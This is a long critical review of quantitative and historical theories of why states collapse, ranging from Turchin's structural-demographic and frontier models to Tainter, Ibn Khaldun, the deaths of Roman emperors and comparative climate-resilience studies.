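Nobody counted the elites in most historical societies, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable quantities that should rise and fall with elite numbers. Georgescu objects in *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023) that published versions of the index for modern societies calculate elite numbers and elite incomes from relative wages instead of measuring them. Relative wages are also part of mass mobilisation potential, so a fall in wages raises two of the index's three factors. The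 index may then appear to show that workers and elites are both under strain when researchers have observed only low wages.

Turchin has written in his newsletter that each part of the theory should ideally have several proxies, and that researchers should first check whether each proxy is suitable. This advice is sensible, but it does not make up for the missing counts of elites.

Critics also question how researchers choose and use their cases. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded to study history with mathematical models. It found that researchers have applied structural-demographic theory more often than they have tested it. Applying the theory to a known case supports it only weakly, because a researcher who starts from a revolution and looks for poverty, frustrated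 elites and debt before it will usually find some of each.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev defend the theory's record in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They say researchers have tested it on at least twenty crises, using several quantitative datasets, and that it did better than its rivals. The simpler idea that misery causes revolt cannot explain when periods of breakdown start and end, because wages were often low during the elites' golden ages, when the state was stable. This is a fair argument for including elites in the explanation. But without a matching set of quiet periods, these tests cannot show how often the theory would predict a crisis that did not happen.

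A forecast avoids the problem of hindsight. In February 2010, Turchin predicted in a letter to *Nature* that political instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He and Korotayev later concluded that it had grown. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reply that one forecast, however accurate, cannot validate a research programme. Instability could only have risen, fallen or stayed the same, so a guess had a fair chance of being correct.

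Coding decisions can also determine the result. In 2019 several founders of Seshat, the databank whose members built CrisisDB, reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. They retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the team had treated them as evidence that the belief was absent. The result reversed when the critics used only the observed data. The error does not affect CrisisDB directly, but researchers face the same kind of choice whenever a chronicle does not mention an uprising or a massacre.

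Many historians make the more basic objection that a few variables cannot capture events that depended on coincidence and personality. Turchin answers that individuals can be unpredictable while large populations follow regular patterns, much as the laws of thermodynamics emerge from the chaotic motion of molecules. The comparison overstates the similarity, since history has only a few dozen well-documented crises and a glass of water has trillions of trillions of molecules.

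### When factions decide to rebel

Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, in *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown*, list three unsolved problems in forecasting political crises, including how to tell when a stable state has developed a hidden but dangerous instability. A model in Lawson and Oak's *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (2014), first circulated in 2013 as *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, suggests why this might be so difficult.

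The model divides a state into factions that produce equal amounts. In each round, a faction decides whether to cooperate or rebel, assuming the others will not change their minds. Cooperating factions pool their output and divide it according to their political power. A rebel faction keeps what it produces, minus a penalty for conflict. Power grows with income, so while everyone cooperates, the powerful factions become more powerful. Rebels lose income but gain political standing.

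The main example has 11 factions, each producing 9.1 per cent of total output. The penalty for rebelling is 2 per cent of total output, so a rebel faction keeps 7.1 per cent. As long as all the factions cooperate, each faction's share of income equals its share of power, so a faction gains by rebelling once its share of power falls below 7.1 per cent.

Whether the revolt spreads depends on the power of the other factions. A faction that rebels takes away 9.1 per cent of the production but had been receiving only 7.1 per cent, so the income of every remaining faction falls by about 2 per cent. If the next weakest faction has 8 per cent of the power, it still does better by cooperating, and the revolt stays isolated. If it has 7.2 per cent, its income drops to 7.05 per cent and it rebels too. Together, the two departures cut the remaining factions' income by about 4.5 per cent, enough to drive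 out a faction with 7.4 per cent of the power. Each departure has a larger effect than the one before, and soon only the leading faction is left. Power then becomes more equal, until the factions find it worthwhile to cooperate again.

The weaker factions tend to converge on similar levels of power, so many of them approach the limit together. If ten factions each have just over 7.1 per cent of the total power, the leader has almost 29 per cent, more than three times an equal share. The leader can afford wars and monuments, and no faction has rebelled yet, but a single defection could bring the state down. Lawson and Oak therefore conclude that a state is least stable when its leadership is at the height of its power.

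The cycle persisted when Lawson and Oak changed many of the details, for example by adding some randomness to the factions' decisions or making distant provinces easier to lose. Very large random disturbances kept states from forming properly. Factions could do better in the long run if they planned ahead and took turns in power, and Lawson and Oak compare such factions to parties in a democracy. They also note that a state could stay stable by deliberately limiting its own power to keep the distribution of resources fairly equal.

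Their historical evidence is much weaker than their mathematics. They acknowledge that they selected their examples and did not test the model on data. Persia under Xerxes is one example, but the Persian Empire put down the revolts at the start of his reign and lasted another century and a half. Another is the break-up of Alexander's empire, which came after he died without an adult heir, but the model does not include deaths or heirs. It also leaves out force against rebels, which many governments have used to stop a first revolt from spreading.

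The faction model and structural-demographic theory predict different conditions in the years before a crisis. In Turchin's index, a state near breakdown should have visible debts and little public trust, while in the faction model its leaders may be richer than ever. Historians could in principle compare state budgets before many breakdowns to see which pattern is more common, but few premodern budgets survive.

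### The violent deaths of Roman emperors

Conflict among elites is most dangerous to the ruler, and Rome has the best-known record of it. In *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021) analysed how long emperors reigned before dying violently. They started with a list by the engineer Joseph Saleh of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. Of these, 43 (62 per cent) died violently. The figure includes murders, suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies.

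The team used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. An emperor who died of natural causes counts as a partial observation, because he was at risk of a violent death only until then. The main quantity is the hazard rate, here the chance that an emperor who has survived to a given year will die violently during it. If violent deaths came at random, the hazard rate would stay constant throughout a reign.

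An emperor's risk of violent death was highest just after he took power. It declined until about his thirteenth year, then jumped before declining again. The team's fitted curve implies that, if nothing else killed them first, about 17 per cent of emperors would die violently within a year, 44 per cent within five years, and only another 10 per cent or so in the eight years after that. It also implies that a quarter would never die violently however long they reigned. The team's statement that three out of four emperors died violently is based on this estimate, but the recorded share is 62 per cent.

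The early danger is easy to explain, since a new emperor had rivals and had not yet secured the army's loyalty. The jump after thirteen years is less certain. The team chose a type of curve in which the risk can only fall, except for one sudden jump. Saleh fitted a different curve to the same emperors and found a gradual rise from about the eleventh year to a peak at the fifteenth. Both results suggest that long reigns became dangerous again, but they depend on a few emperors, such as Nero, Domitian and Gallienus. Saleh suggests that an emperor's old enemies may have regrouped by then, or new ones emerged.

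Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who came to power in other ways, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Soldiers and officials already accepted an heir's claim, whereas a general who seized power showed other generals that they could do the same. Usurpers also tended to appear in troubled times, when any emperor would have been in danger, so inheritance may not explain the whole difference.

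The study does not count the emperors killed by their own supporters, but many of the best-known murders were of this kind. An emperor could not keep armed men away from himself, because he needed them for protection against everyone else. Officers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, killed Caligula in 41. The plot against Commodus in 192 included his mistress, his chamberlain and the commander of the guard. Guardsmen killed his successor, Pertinax, less than three months into his reign, and Aurelian's own officers killed him in 275.

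Outside shocks could make these supporters more dangerous. Ramos and colleagues cite research by Cornelius Christian and Liam Elbourne, who linked low rainfall to assassinations. In their account, dry years left soldiers hungry and therefore more likely to mutiny and kill the emperor.

Those who murdered a Roman emperor usually aimed to replace him, and the empire survived dozens of such murders. But each change of ruler cost money, because new emperors paid the soldiers a bonus to secure their loyalty. After Pertinax's murder, the Praetorian Guard sold the throne to Didius Julianus, who promised each man 25,000 sesterces, several years' pay. More than twenty emperors held power between 235 and 284. Over roughly the same period, the silver content of the main Roman coin fell from almost half to less than 5 per cent, as the government struggled to pay for foreign and civil wars.

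## Loss of cohesion and the rising cost of rule

Roman emperors paid their soldiers heavily for loyalty and often did not get it. Ibn Khaldun, a North African historian and court official, thought that rulers begin to buy support when they have lost asabiyya, the solidarity that lets a group act together and hold power. He believed that money could not buy this solidarity. *The Muqaddimah*, his 1377 introduction to his history of the world, explains how dynasties gain and lose it.

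### Ibn Khaldun's four generations

Asabiyya grows out of hardship. Desert clans have no walls or garrisons, so they must defend themselves, and people fight hardest beside relatives and close companions. Ibn Khaldun thought shared descent mattered only because it creates close contact, so allies and clients can also come to share a clan's solidarity. A clan with strong asabiyya absorbs its neighbours until it can take a kingdom from a declining dynasty.

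Once in power, the ruler wants to keep it for himself. His relatives helped him win power and have almost as good a claim to it, so he pushes them aside and gives the ministries, army commands and tax offices to clients from outside the family. His kinsmen's children grow up thinking of their army pay as a wage, and few people will risk their lives for one.

Comfort also makes rule more expensive. As soldiers and courtiers get used to better food, clothes and houses, they need higher pay, while tax revenue stays more or less fixed. Suppose a government has 1 million coins a year for its army. It can pay 100,000 soldiers at 10 coins each, but only 50,000 at 20 coins each. The army shrinks even though the state is as rich as before, and the remaining soldiers have never experienced hardship.

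Ibn Khaldun describes the decline of a ruling family generation by generation. The founder knows how much effort his success took. His son learns from him directly, and his grandson copies the practices handed down to him. The great-grandson believes that people obey him because of his birth. He treats his followers with contempt, and they transfer their loyalty to someone else. Ibn Khaldun puts a generation at forty years and says that a dynasty rarely lasts more than three generations, or 120 years.

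He allowed several exceptions. A worn-out dynasty can survive if nobody attacks it. A large dynasty lasts longer because its outlying provinces break away one at a time. A ruler can also recruit tough outsiders, as the sultans of Egypt did when they bought new slave soldiers to replace the pampered sons of earlier recruits.

The theory fits some of the dynasties that Ibn Khaldun knew best. The Almohads, who came from the Berber tribes of the Atlas Mountains, took Marrakesh in 1147 and lost it to another Berber dynasty in 1269, 122 years later. But the exceptions it allows make the theory hard to refute. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries, which a defender could explain by its size and its recruitment of soldiers from Christian villages. The claim that dynasties weaken with age is easier to check, because it implies that old states are more likely to end than young ones.

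In this account, decay is the main cause of a dynasty's fall, and the challenger is only the trigger.

### Turchin's frontier model

In *Historical Dynamics* (2003), Peter Turchin turned the theory into a computer model. The Computational Model Library's *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* describes it as essentially a formalisation of Ibn Khaldun. However, Ibn Khaldun traced solidarity mainly to desert poverty and kinship, while Turchin traces it mainly to conflict with people who differ greatly, for example in religion and way of life. He calls the border between two such peoples a metaethnic frontier.

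The model divides a map into squares, each with a level of asabiyya, *C*, between 0 and 1. *Implementing Turchin's Metaethnic Frontier Theory With NetLogo* (2019) gives the two rules that change it at each step:

- In a square that borders another state, *C* becomes *C* + *gC*(1 − *C*).
- In a square surrounded by its own empire, *C* becomes *C* − *dC*.

Here *g* is the growth rate and *d* the decay rate. If *g* is 0.2, asabiyya in a border square rises from 0.1 to above 0.5 in twelve steps, then grows more slowly as it approaches 1. If *d* is 0.1, an interior square loses half its asabiyya in about seven steps.

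An empire's power depends on its size and average asabiyya, and fades with distance from its centre. A square captures a neighbour if its power exceeds the neighbour's by a set margin. An empire dissolves if its average asabiyya falls below a threshold, even when nobody is attacking it.

Growth causes the decline, because a larger empire has a smaller share of its land on the border. An empire of 4 by 4 squares has 12 of its 16 squares on the edge, while one of 20 by 20 has 76 of its 400. If asabiyya eventually reaches 1 along the edge and 0 everywhere else, the average is 0.75 in the small empire and 0.19 in the large one. In the 2019 version, average asabiyya fell as the surviving empires grew, and a new empire appeared where two old ones met. The programmer warned that his version might differ from Turchin's in some details.

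The model links outside and internal causes. A dangerous neighbour threatens an empire but also keeps its border provinces united, so an empire that defeats all its neighbours removes the source of its solidarity.

Evidence would count against the model if it showed that large empires regularly start far from any contested frontier, that solidarity lasts as well in secure heartlands as on dangerous borders, or that asabiyya falls only after an empire has begun to lose territory. *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires* (2015) uses a simpler version of the model, with linked equations for size and asabiyya, and finds that asabiyya falls first.

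Researchers have mainly tested where empires start. Turchin's own test, for which *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory* provides maps of Europe and its neighbours, found that most large states began in regions with a history as frontiers. In China, most of the dynasties that unified the country started in the north, near the steppe, although the Ming started in the south. A related 2013 model by Turchin and other researchers simulates where large states formed as military technology spread. According to *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019), the model accounts for 65 per cent of the variance in the historical data. It loses its predictive power if the technology starts in random places.

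In his 2005 book *War and Peace and War*, quoted in a review on Econlib, Turchin also predicted that Western intrusion would eventually provoke a response from Islamic societies, "possibly in the form of a new theocratic caliphate". Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014. This counts in the theory's favour, though Turchin gave no date and hedged the forecast.

All of these tests concern the rise of states. They provide little evidence that lost solidarity brought states down, because nobody has measured asabiyya directly over the life of an empire. Inferring it from victories and defeats would be circular.

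### Four well-governed states

Turchin's model leaves out how rulers behave. In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Blanton, Feinman and colleagues argue that rulers' behavior was the main cause of breakdown in four states.

One explanation for the loss of cohesion starts with how a government gets its money. A ruler who lives off his own mines or estates can ignore public opinion, but one who depends on ordinary taxpayers needs their cooperation. Taxpayers are more willing to pay if taxes are fair, officials are honest and the government provides services such as roads and famine relief. If leaders stop meeting these conditions, people avoid taxes, services get worse, and even more people lose confidence.

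One study scored 30 premodern states from around the world on the quality of their government. The better-governed states had fewer tax revolts and succession crises, but they did not last significantly longer. Their policies stayed largely intact for an average of 166 years, compared with 152 for the more autocratic states. When they did break down, the damage to population and farming tended to be worse. The study suggests that good government had tied towns, regions and religious groups closely together, so more of these ties broke when it failed. The comparison of damage covers only 19 states, and the well-governed ones also tended to have larger populations and more trade to lose.

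The team then looked closely at four of the better-governed states.

| State | Broken commitment, according to the study | What happened later | Outside pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China | The Jiajing emperor (died 1566) neglected government for Daoist ritual, and the Wanli emperor (died 1620) pursued personal wealth | The dynasty ended in 1644 | Severe drought and epidemics around 1640, and Manchu attacks |
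| Mughal India | Aurangzeb (ruled 1658–1707) abandoned religious neutrality and taxed Hindus more heavily | The empire lost most of its power by the mid-eighteenth century | A Persian army sacked Delhi in 1739 |
| Rome | Commodus (ruled alone 180–192) neglected government to perform as a gladiator | A long crisis began in 235, but the empire survived | The Antonine plague, then Persian and Germanic attacks |
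| Venice | The governing council failed to punish the family of Doge Giovanni Corner in the 1620s | The republic ended in 1797 | Plague in 1630–1631, Ottoman wars, trade moving to the Atlantic, and Napoleon |

Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2024), in *Political Collapse*, could not identify any outside cause for these collapses, such as drought, an epidemic or conquest by a stronger enemy. They say three of the states were eventually conquered, but only after their governments had become much weaker.

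They may not have searched systematically for outside causes. They took up the question of collapse after the original research was designed, out of concern about the decline of modern democracies, and relied on historians' accounts of each state. Neither article describes checking those accounts against tree rings, ice cores or records of disease. They chose the four cases because they thought the main cause of collapse could be traced to the leaders, and they note that conquest often ended the other states in the sample. The four cases therefore cannot show how common this kind of breakdown was.

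The evidence contradicts the claim that there were no outside causes. The 2020 article itself mentions epidemics and military setbacks in Venice, and a shortage of recruits "at a time of military peril" in Rome. The Ming fell during one of the worst droughts in the dynasty's history, soon after a major eruption. The delays also count against the claim that collapse followed quickly. The Ming lasted 78 years after the Jiajing emperor's death, and Venice lasted about 170 years after the Corner scandal.

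It is still plausible that bad leadership at least left these states less able to deal with later shocks. But Rome had earlier recovered from Nero, who also neglected government to perform in public. His fall in 68 led to a civil war. Vespasian won it the next year and restored order. Rome was under more pressure from disease and enemies when Commodus died, which may be why it recovered less well.

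### Tainter and the cost of solving problems

A state can become too expensive to run even when its rulers keep their promises. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, such as by appointing officials, training specialists, building canals and raising armies. Each of these has a cost, and people usually choose the cheapest and most useful solutions first.

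Suppose a kingdom's first canal takes 100 labourers to maintain and feeds 1,000 people. By the time the kingdom builds its tenth, the best land already has water, so the new canal needs as many labourers but feeds only 50 more people. Total food production still rises, but the tenth canal takes more people to maintain than it can feed. Tainter calls this pattern diminishing marginal returns.

Rome is one of Tainter's main examples. Early conquests paid for themselves with treasure and tribute, and after 167 BCE Roman citizens in Italy stopped paying a direct tax. Once the conquests ended, the government had to fund the army and administration from each year's harvests. It responded to the crises of the third century with a larger army and more officials, which kept the empire going but left taxpayers with less. Some of them had little reason to defend the empire, and in Tainter's view collapse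 can be a sensible way for people to cut costs.

In this theory, decay and outside shocks depend on each other. Problems such as droughts and invasions make a society more complex, and dealing with each one uses up reserves the society needs for the next.

*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) simulates this process in a society of 400 members, who all start as labourers. At each step a random shock, usually small, reduces the available resources. If output per head falls below what the society needs, one labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but the labourers connected to them become more productive.

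The first few administrators are very useful. Later ones help fewer labourers who lack an administrator, and each appointment removes another producer. Output eventually starts to fall, which leads to more appointments, until everyone is an administrator and production stops.

This result depends on the rule that administrators never go back to work as labourers. When Schunck and colleagues let people change roles at random, the society could escape collapse. Real governments have sometimes cut back too. Tainter later cited the Byzantine Empire, which survived the loss of Syria and Egypt by simplifying its army and administration. Schunck and colleagues also say there is little evidence on how complexity has changed over time, so the theory remains hard to test.

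### A growth equation with a rising burden

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, a preprint from August 2026, try to put Tainter's theory into numbers. Their model is named after Benjamin Gompertz, who found in 1825 that the risk of death rises exponentially with age. It has one equation for an empire's territory:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(*αt*))

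Here *x* is the empire's area as a share of its maximum, *r* is its underlying rate of expansion, and *t* is the time in years before (negative) or after (positive) its peak. The term e^(*αt*), called the "chronophage", or time-eater, represents the burden of administration and coordination, which grows at the rate *α*. Long before the peak, this term is close to 0 and the empire grows at nearly the rate *r*. At the peak it equals 1 and growth stops. Afterwards the empire shrinks faster and faster.

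For the British Empire, they estimate that *r* was 0.013 and *α* was 0.07 a year, with a peak in 1923. In 1873, the burden cancelled about 3 per cent of the expansion rate. By 1953, the burden was eight times the expansion rate, and the fitted empire was losing about 9 per cent of its territory a year.

They fitted the curve to four maritime empires (British, French, Spanish and Portuguese), six land empires (including the Mongol and Mughal), and four wartime ones (Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, Napoleonic France and Fascist Italy). The typical error was between 3 and 11 per cent of the empire's largest area. That is fairly close, but the curve has four adjustable numbers for each empire, which makes a close fit easier to get.

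The equation assumes the decline it is supposed to explain. If *α* is above zero, every empire must rise, peak and shrink. The preprint includes two other derivations, one from information theory and one from economics, but both also assume a growing burden. This burden grows at the same rate whatever the empire's size, and it continues to grow after most of the territory has gone. Tainter's theory suggests it should ease somewhat when there is less to govern.

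Some of the fitted values are hard to interpret as administrative costs. For Imperial Japan, *α* is 8 a year, so the burden grows almost 3,000-fold every year. The curve simply reproduces the empire's sudden end in 1945. For the Islamic Caliphate, the burden grows by only about 5 per cent in a century. Its fitted curve is almost symmetrical, at 38 per cent of its maximum a century before the peak and 37 per cent a century after, although the preprint describes all fourteen empires as following an asymmetric pattern.

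### What the data preparation removed

Roman and colleagues smoothed out some of the most abrupt losses before fitting the curve. In their source, the Mongol Empire shrinks from 24 million square kilometres in 1309 to 11 million in 1310, and Portugal loses 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. They argue that these jumps probably reflect how the data were recorded. Their concern is reasonable for the Mongol Empire, which broke up over decades.

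It is much less convincing for Portugal, because Brazil really did declare independence in 1822. Napoleon's invasion of Portugal in 1807 had driven the royal court to Rio de Janeiro, and Brazilians later resisted attempts to make Brazil a colony again, so an outside shock helped cause the largest loss in the empire's history. The smoothed curve puts the empire's peak in 1823, the year after Brazil left. Sudden losses are some of the best evidence for distinguishing a shock from gradual decay, so smoothing them out favours gradual decay as the explanation.

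The team also replaced each empire's observations with 20 evenly spaced points on a smooth curve drawn through them, and measured the error against those points. Twenty points drawn through eight observations contain no more information than the original eight, so the reported errors measure how well one smooth curve matches another.

The data for Qing China extend beyond the dynasty's fall in 1912, with points for 1949 and 1979 that count only the territory governed from Taiwan. The People's Republic governed most of the former Qing lands in those years, so a change of government on the mainland accounts for much of the apparent decline.

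Roman and colleagues also limit their model to empires that had stable institutions, expanded persistently, dominated their region while they grew and needed few resources for their early expansion. They exclude eight empires that fail at least one of these conditions, including the Roman, Byzantine, Ottoman and Ming. Stating where a model applies is sensible, but requiring regional dominance removes empires whose history depended heavily on strong rivals, and they excluded Rome partly because its long plateau does not fit a single rise and fall. So a pattern that appears after these exclusions cannot be a general law of empires.

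### Why the same curve fits different causes

The growing term in the equation could instead stand for the strength of an empire's enemies. Suppose an empire's neighbours learn its military methods and their power grows by 7 per cent a year. They first slow its expansion, then stop it, and finally take its land. The curve and the fitted numbers would be identical, but the cause of the decline would lie outside the empire.

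The wartime cases show that this problem is real. The curve fits both Nazi Germany and the Mughal Empire with an error of 7 per cent. Roman and colleagues concede that outside resistance shaped the wartime cases, but argue that it worked by raising the internal cost of holding territory. Germany did have trouble supplying its armies and controlling occupied countries, but Soviet, American and British forces drove it out of the land it had taken.

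A stronger test would measure the cost of holding territory separately from the territory itself, and check whether the cost rose before the losses began. Roman and colleagues offer such figures for only three of the fourteen empires. The number of posts in Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954. That is a nearly 18-fold increase, but the fitted burden would have grown 45-fold over the same period. Even 18,000 posts were a small expense for a country of 50 million people.

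In Qing China, government spending grew by about 2 per cent a year, close to the fitted rate of 1.6 per cent. The team attributes the worsening finances mainly to the cost of fighting rebellions, so the spending may have been as much a result of the crisis as a cause. For Germany, they use the square root of GDP, which grew by about 3 per cent a year. GDP itself grew about twice as fast and would not have matched the model. GDP is also an odd measure of a burden, since a larger economy would normally help a state to hold its territory.

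## Why the same shock ended some states and spared others

When a drought strikes two kingdoms and only one falls, the drought alone cannot explain the difference. Historians can look at how the kingdoms differed, such as in their grain stores or the loyalty of their armies. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference in 1843. In its strict form, the two cases must be alike in everything except one circumstance, and no two kingdoms are that similar. The comparison still helps if the shock was about equally severe in both places and if similar internal differences appear in many pairs.

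Comparison also guards against the bias that comes from studying only states that fell. Suppose severe drought strikes 100 of 200 kingdoms in a century, and ten of those 100 fall, as do ten of the other 100. Drought makes no difference in this example, but a historian who writes only about the ten kingdoms that fell during a drought will have ten persuasive case studies blaming drought. The same bias affects explanations based on internal decay.

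### Shared climates, different outcomes

Daniel Hoyer and his colleagues argue in *Navigating polycrisis* that researchers should compare all, or at least many, of the societies that lived through the same climate. In their examples, the Byzantine and Ottoman empires survived decades of bad weather, famine and plague. The Phoenician cities and New Kingdom Egypt outlasted the dry period in which the Hittite Empire broke up. Several cities in Mexico and Central America thrived during the droughts that hurt the Maya. Other states, such as Romanov Russia, fell without any obvious environmental stress.

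Some of these classifications are debatable. New Kingdom Egypt lost its territories in the Levant and ended about a century after the Hittite Empire did, so whether it survived depends on the period considered. Hoyer's team also lists the Tang among the dynasties that fell without a major environmental stress, although Kempf and colleagues report a sharp drop in rainfall after 900.

England and France, a closer comparison, both went through the cold centuries of the Little Ice Age, with failed harvests and repeated epidemics. The cold may have contributed to the serious political turmoil in both countries in the 1640s and 1650s, but it does not explain why their other civil wars came at different times or why unrest also occurred outside the coldest years. Between 1789 and 1870, in a milder climate, France had several revolutions and England had none. Hoyer's team attributes the difference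 to lower structural-demographic pressures in England and a government still able to carry out reforms.

The team concludes that environmental forces can never explain historical change by themselves, which goes further than the evidence. Some states survived, which shows that the shocks they faced were not always enough to end a state, but it doesn't rule out that another shock could have been.

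### The same state at different times

Comparing a state with its own past keeps much of its geography and culture constant. In the first half of Qing rule in China (1644–1911), several serious droughts and famines caused little unrest. The government ran granaries and gave food to people in need. The largest civil war of those years, from 1673 to 1681, began when three generals feared losing their provinces.

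By the nineteenth century, China's population had outgrown the good farmland, and far more men competed for government posts than could get them. Neglect and corruption had also damaged the granaries. Droughts and floods much like the earlier ones now coincided with enormous revolts. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations.

This is good evidence that the condition of the state mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the later Qing also fought Britain and other foreign powers, and so faced more pressure overall.

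The Ottoman Empire survived a combination of shocks that might have ended it. A drought in the 1590s was, by one estimate, the worst in the empire's history. Local elites led a series of revolts, and parts of the empire lost half or more of their people between the 1580s and the 1630s. These decades were catastrophic for many families in Anatolia, but the empire lasted another three centuries. Hoyer's team thinks the state survived partly because it maintained its water supplies and relief systems. The deaths also left more land for each survivor.

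Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, lost much of its population in the ninth century CE. Some scholars blame drought, but other settlements in the valley grew as the city shrank, including some in the valley's driest parts. After about 800, elite houses grew relative to ordinary ones. Hoyer's team concludes that many residents left because of growing inequality, though drought may have added to the pressure. Haldon, Binois-Roman and Izdebski also associate greater inequality at the start of a crisis with lower resilience.

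Among 26 early settlements in the region, those with more shared public spaces and infrastructure tended to stay at their peak longer. Causation could run in either direction, since a city that prospers for centuries has more time to build plazas.

### The Sasanian Empire in its driest years

*Navigating polycrisis* includes the fall of the Sasanian Empire, which ruled Persia and Mesopotamia from 224 to 651 CE, among the severe crises that took place in a bad climate. In *The Climatic Resilience of the Sasanian Empire*, Jacobson, Gascoigne and Fleitmann (2025) dispute that climate helped bring the empire down. They compared nine records of past moisture from caves, lakes and a peat deposit.

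In several of the records, the driest years of Sasanian rule fall between about 480 and 540. The empire grew stronger during much of this period. From 498 its kings reformed taxation, built forts and canals and expanded trade, and between 619 and 628 they controlled more territory than ever before. The decline began in 622, when the Byzantines counter-attacked. The seventh century was, on average, the wettest of the first millennium in these records, so if drought caused the fall, its effect was delayed by about a century.

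The same dry period seems to have done much more damage to Himyar, a kingdom in what is now Yemen. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that irrigation was part of the reason. Many Persian farmers used qanats, underground tunnels that carry water from upland aquifers to dry plains. Little of this water evaporates, and the flow changes only slightly between wet and dry years. Himyar relied on above-ground dams and terraces, which lost more water and needed many more workers to repair. But Himyar also faced an invasion by the kingdom of Aksum, from across the Red Sea, in about 525.

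Jacobson and colleagues see Persia's failure to repair its ruined canals mainly as a symptom of its decline, because a state that is falling apart cannot organise enough workers. Historians once treated the ruined canals as a cause of that decline.

The study's evidence has a serious gap in Lower Mesopotamia, one of the Sasanian Empire's main farming regions. The only detailed moisture record from there does not match most of the others. It shows no sign of drying before about 540 and suggests slightly drier conditions from 620 to 680. The region, an important source of tax revenue, may therefore have escaped the worst of the early drought and had drier weather during the empire's decline. It also has no good temperature records for these centuries, and the dates of all the moisture records are uncertain by decades. The study is strong evidence against the claim that a long drought destroyed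 the empire, but weaker evidence that climate had no effect.

### Persia and Byzantium after the same war

In the 630s and 640s, Arab armies attacked both the Sasanian and Byzantine empires. The two had just fought each other for a quarter of a century and had both suffered outbreaks of plague. The last Sasanian king died in 651 while fleeing the invaders. The Byzantine Empire lost perhaps two-thirds of its territory and up to three-quarters of its revenue within ten years, but it survived.

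Haldon and colleagues give five reasons for its survival:

- the mountains and harsh weather of Anatolia allowed a cheap defence;
- changes in the climate happened to favour grain and livestock there;
- officials could still collect and distribute what resources remained;
- a shared Christian ideology supported the emperor's authority;
- provincial elites increasingly depended on the court for their rank.

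The caliphate's internal conflicts also gave the Byzantines some relief.

Persia was much more divided. Its last king, Yazdegerd III, came to the throne at eight, after a civil war in which many governors and regional kings had declared independence. But the two empires also differed in geography. Constantinople had the sea and its walls, while the Persian capital, Ctesiphon, stood on the Mesopotamian plain, within easy reach of armies from Arabia. So even though the empires had much in common, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in their fates was due to politics.

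### Protection against one kind of shock

A state can be well prepared for one disaster and almost helpless against another. Haldon, Eisenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons from the past, policies for the future*, give the example of Constantinople's grain supply from Egypt. Officials had planned for shipwrecks, spoiled cargoes and bad winds, so the system had spare capacity. Shipments seem to have fallen after plague arrived in the 540s, but recovered within five years. Spare capacity on the route was no help when the Persians conquered Egypt several decades later and the shipments stopped completely.

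The Black Death also affected places differently. It made labour scarce across Europe, and landlords in eastern Europe responded by tying peasants more tightly to the land. English landlords also tried to keep control of their workers, but serfdom in England had begun to decline before the plague and did not recover.

Severe droughts struck the Maya in two periods. After the first, many cities in the lowlands of northern Guatemala emptied between about 150 and 200 CE, but the population recovered within decades. In the following centuries, the Maya built reservoirs and terraces that helped them survive frequent dry years, and the lowland population grew to at least three million. These works needed constant maintenance, though, and they allowed many people to live far from permanent water.

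Drought returned between 780 and 950, when Maya states were also fighting each other and trade routes had moved away. This time people abandoned most of the large inland cities and did not rebuild them, even when the rains improved. Haldon and colleagues, in *Demystifying Collapse*, count this as a real collapse. They think Maya society had become too dependent on its existing technology. However, the two dry periods may not have been equally severe.

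A state's resilience varies with the kind of shock, and an investment that raises its resilience to one kind can lower its resilience to another. The simple model of shock and resilience omits these differences because it treats resilience as a single number.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Scheffer and colleagues looked for fragility before each Pueblo transformation by measuring how quickly life returned to normal after a disturbance. A simple equation shows why this might work:

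*x*(next year) = *φx*(this year) + new disturbance

Here *x* is how far building activity is above or below its usual level, and *φ* is the share of that gap that remains a year later. After five years, about 3 per cent of the gap is left if *φ* is 0.5, and 59 per cent if *φ* is 0.9. As the forces that restore normal life weaken, *φ* moves closer to 1.

This has two measurable effects. Each year becomes more similar to the one before, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The fluctuations also get larger, because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. With disturbances of the same size, the variance of *x* is about four times as large when *φ* is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

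The team measured building activity by counting the trees felled each year between about 500 and 1300 CE, using timber from archaeological sites. For climate, they used tree-ring estimates of how much of the region could grow maize without irrigation. They removed the long-term trend in tree-felling and measured autocorrelation and variability over a moving window, usually 60 years long. Both increased before four of the five transformations. Using random series with similar patterns of fluctuation, the team estimated a 0.4 per cent probability that such increases in autocorrelation would occur by chance.

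Climate alone does not explain when societies changed. Bad periods for maize occurred throughout the eight centuries, often without a collapse in building. In the twelfth century, building began to decline before the major mid-century drought. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing villages used up nearby resources and became more unequal and violent. People may have stayed too long because they had invested so much in their houses, fields and rituals.

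Slow recovery has other possible explanations, such as people habitually doing what they did the year before. The team argues that habit would not explain the larger fluctuations and would have made building follow the climate less closely. In most periods, the link between building and maize conditions grew stronger, although it was statistically significant in only one.

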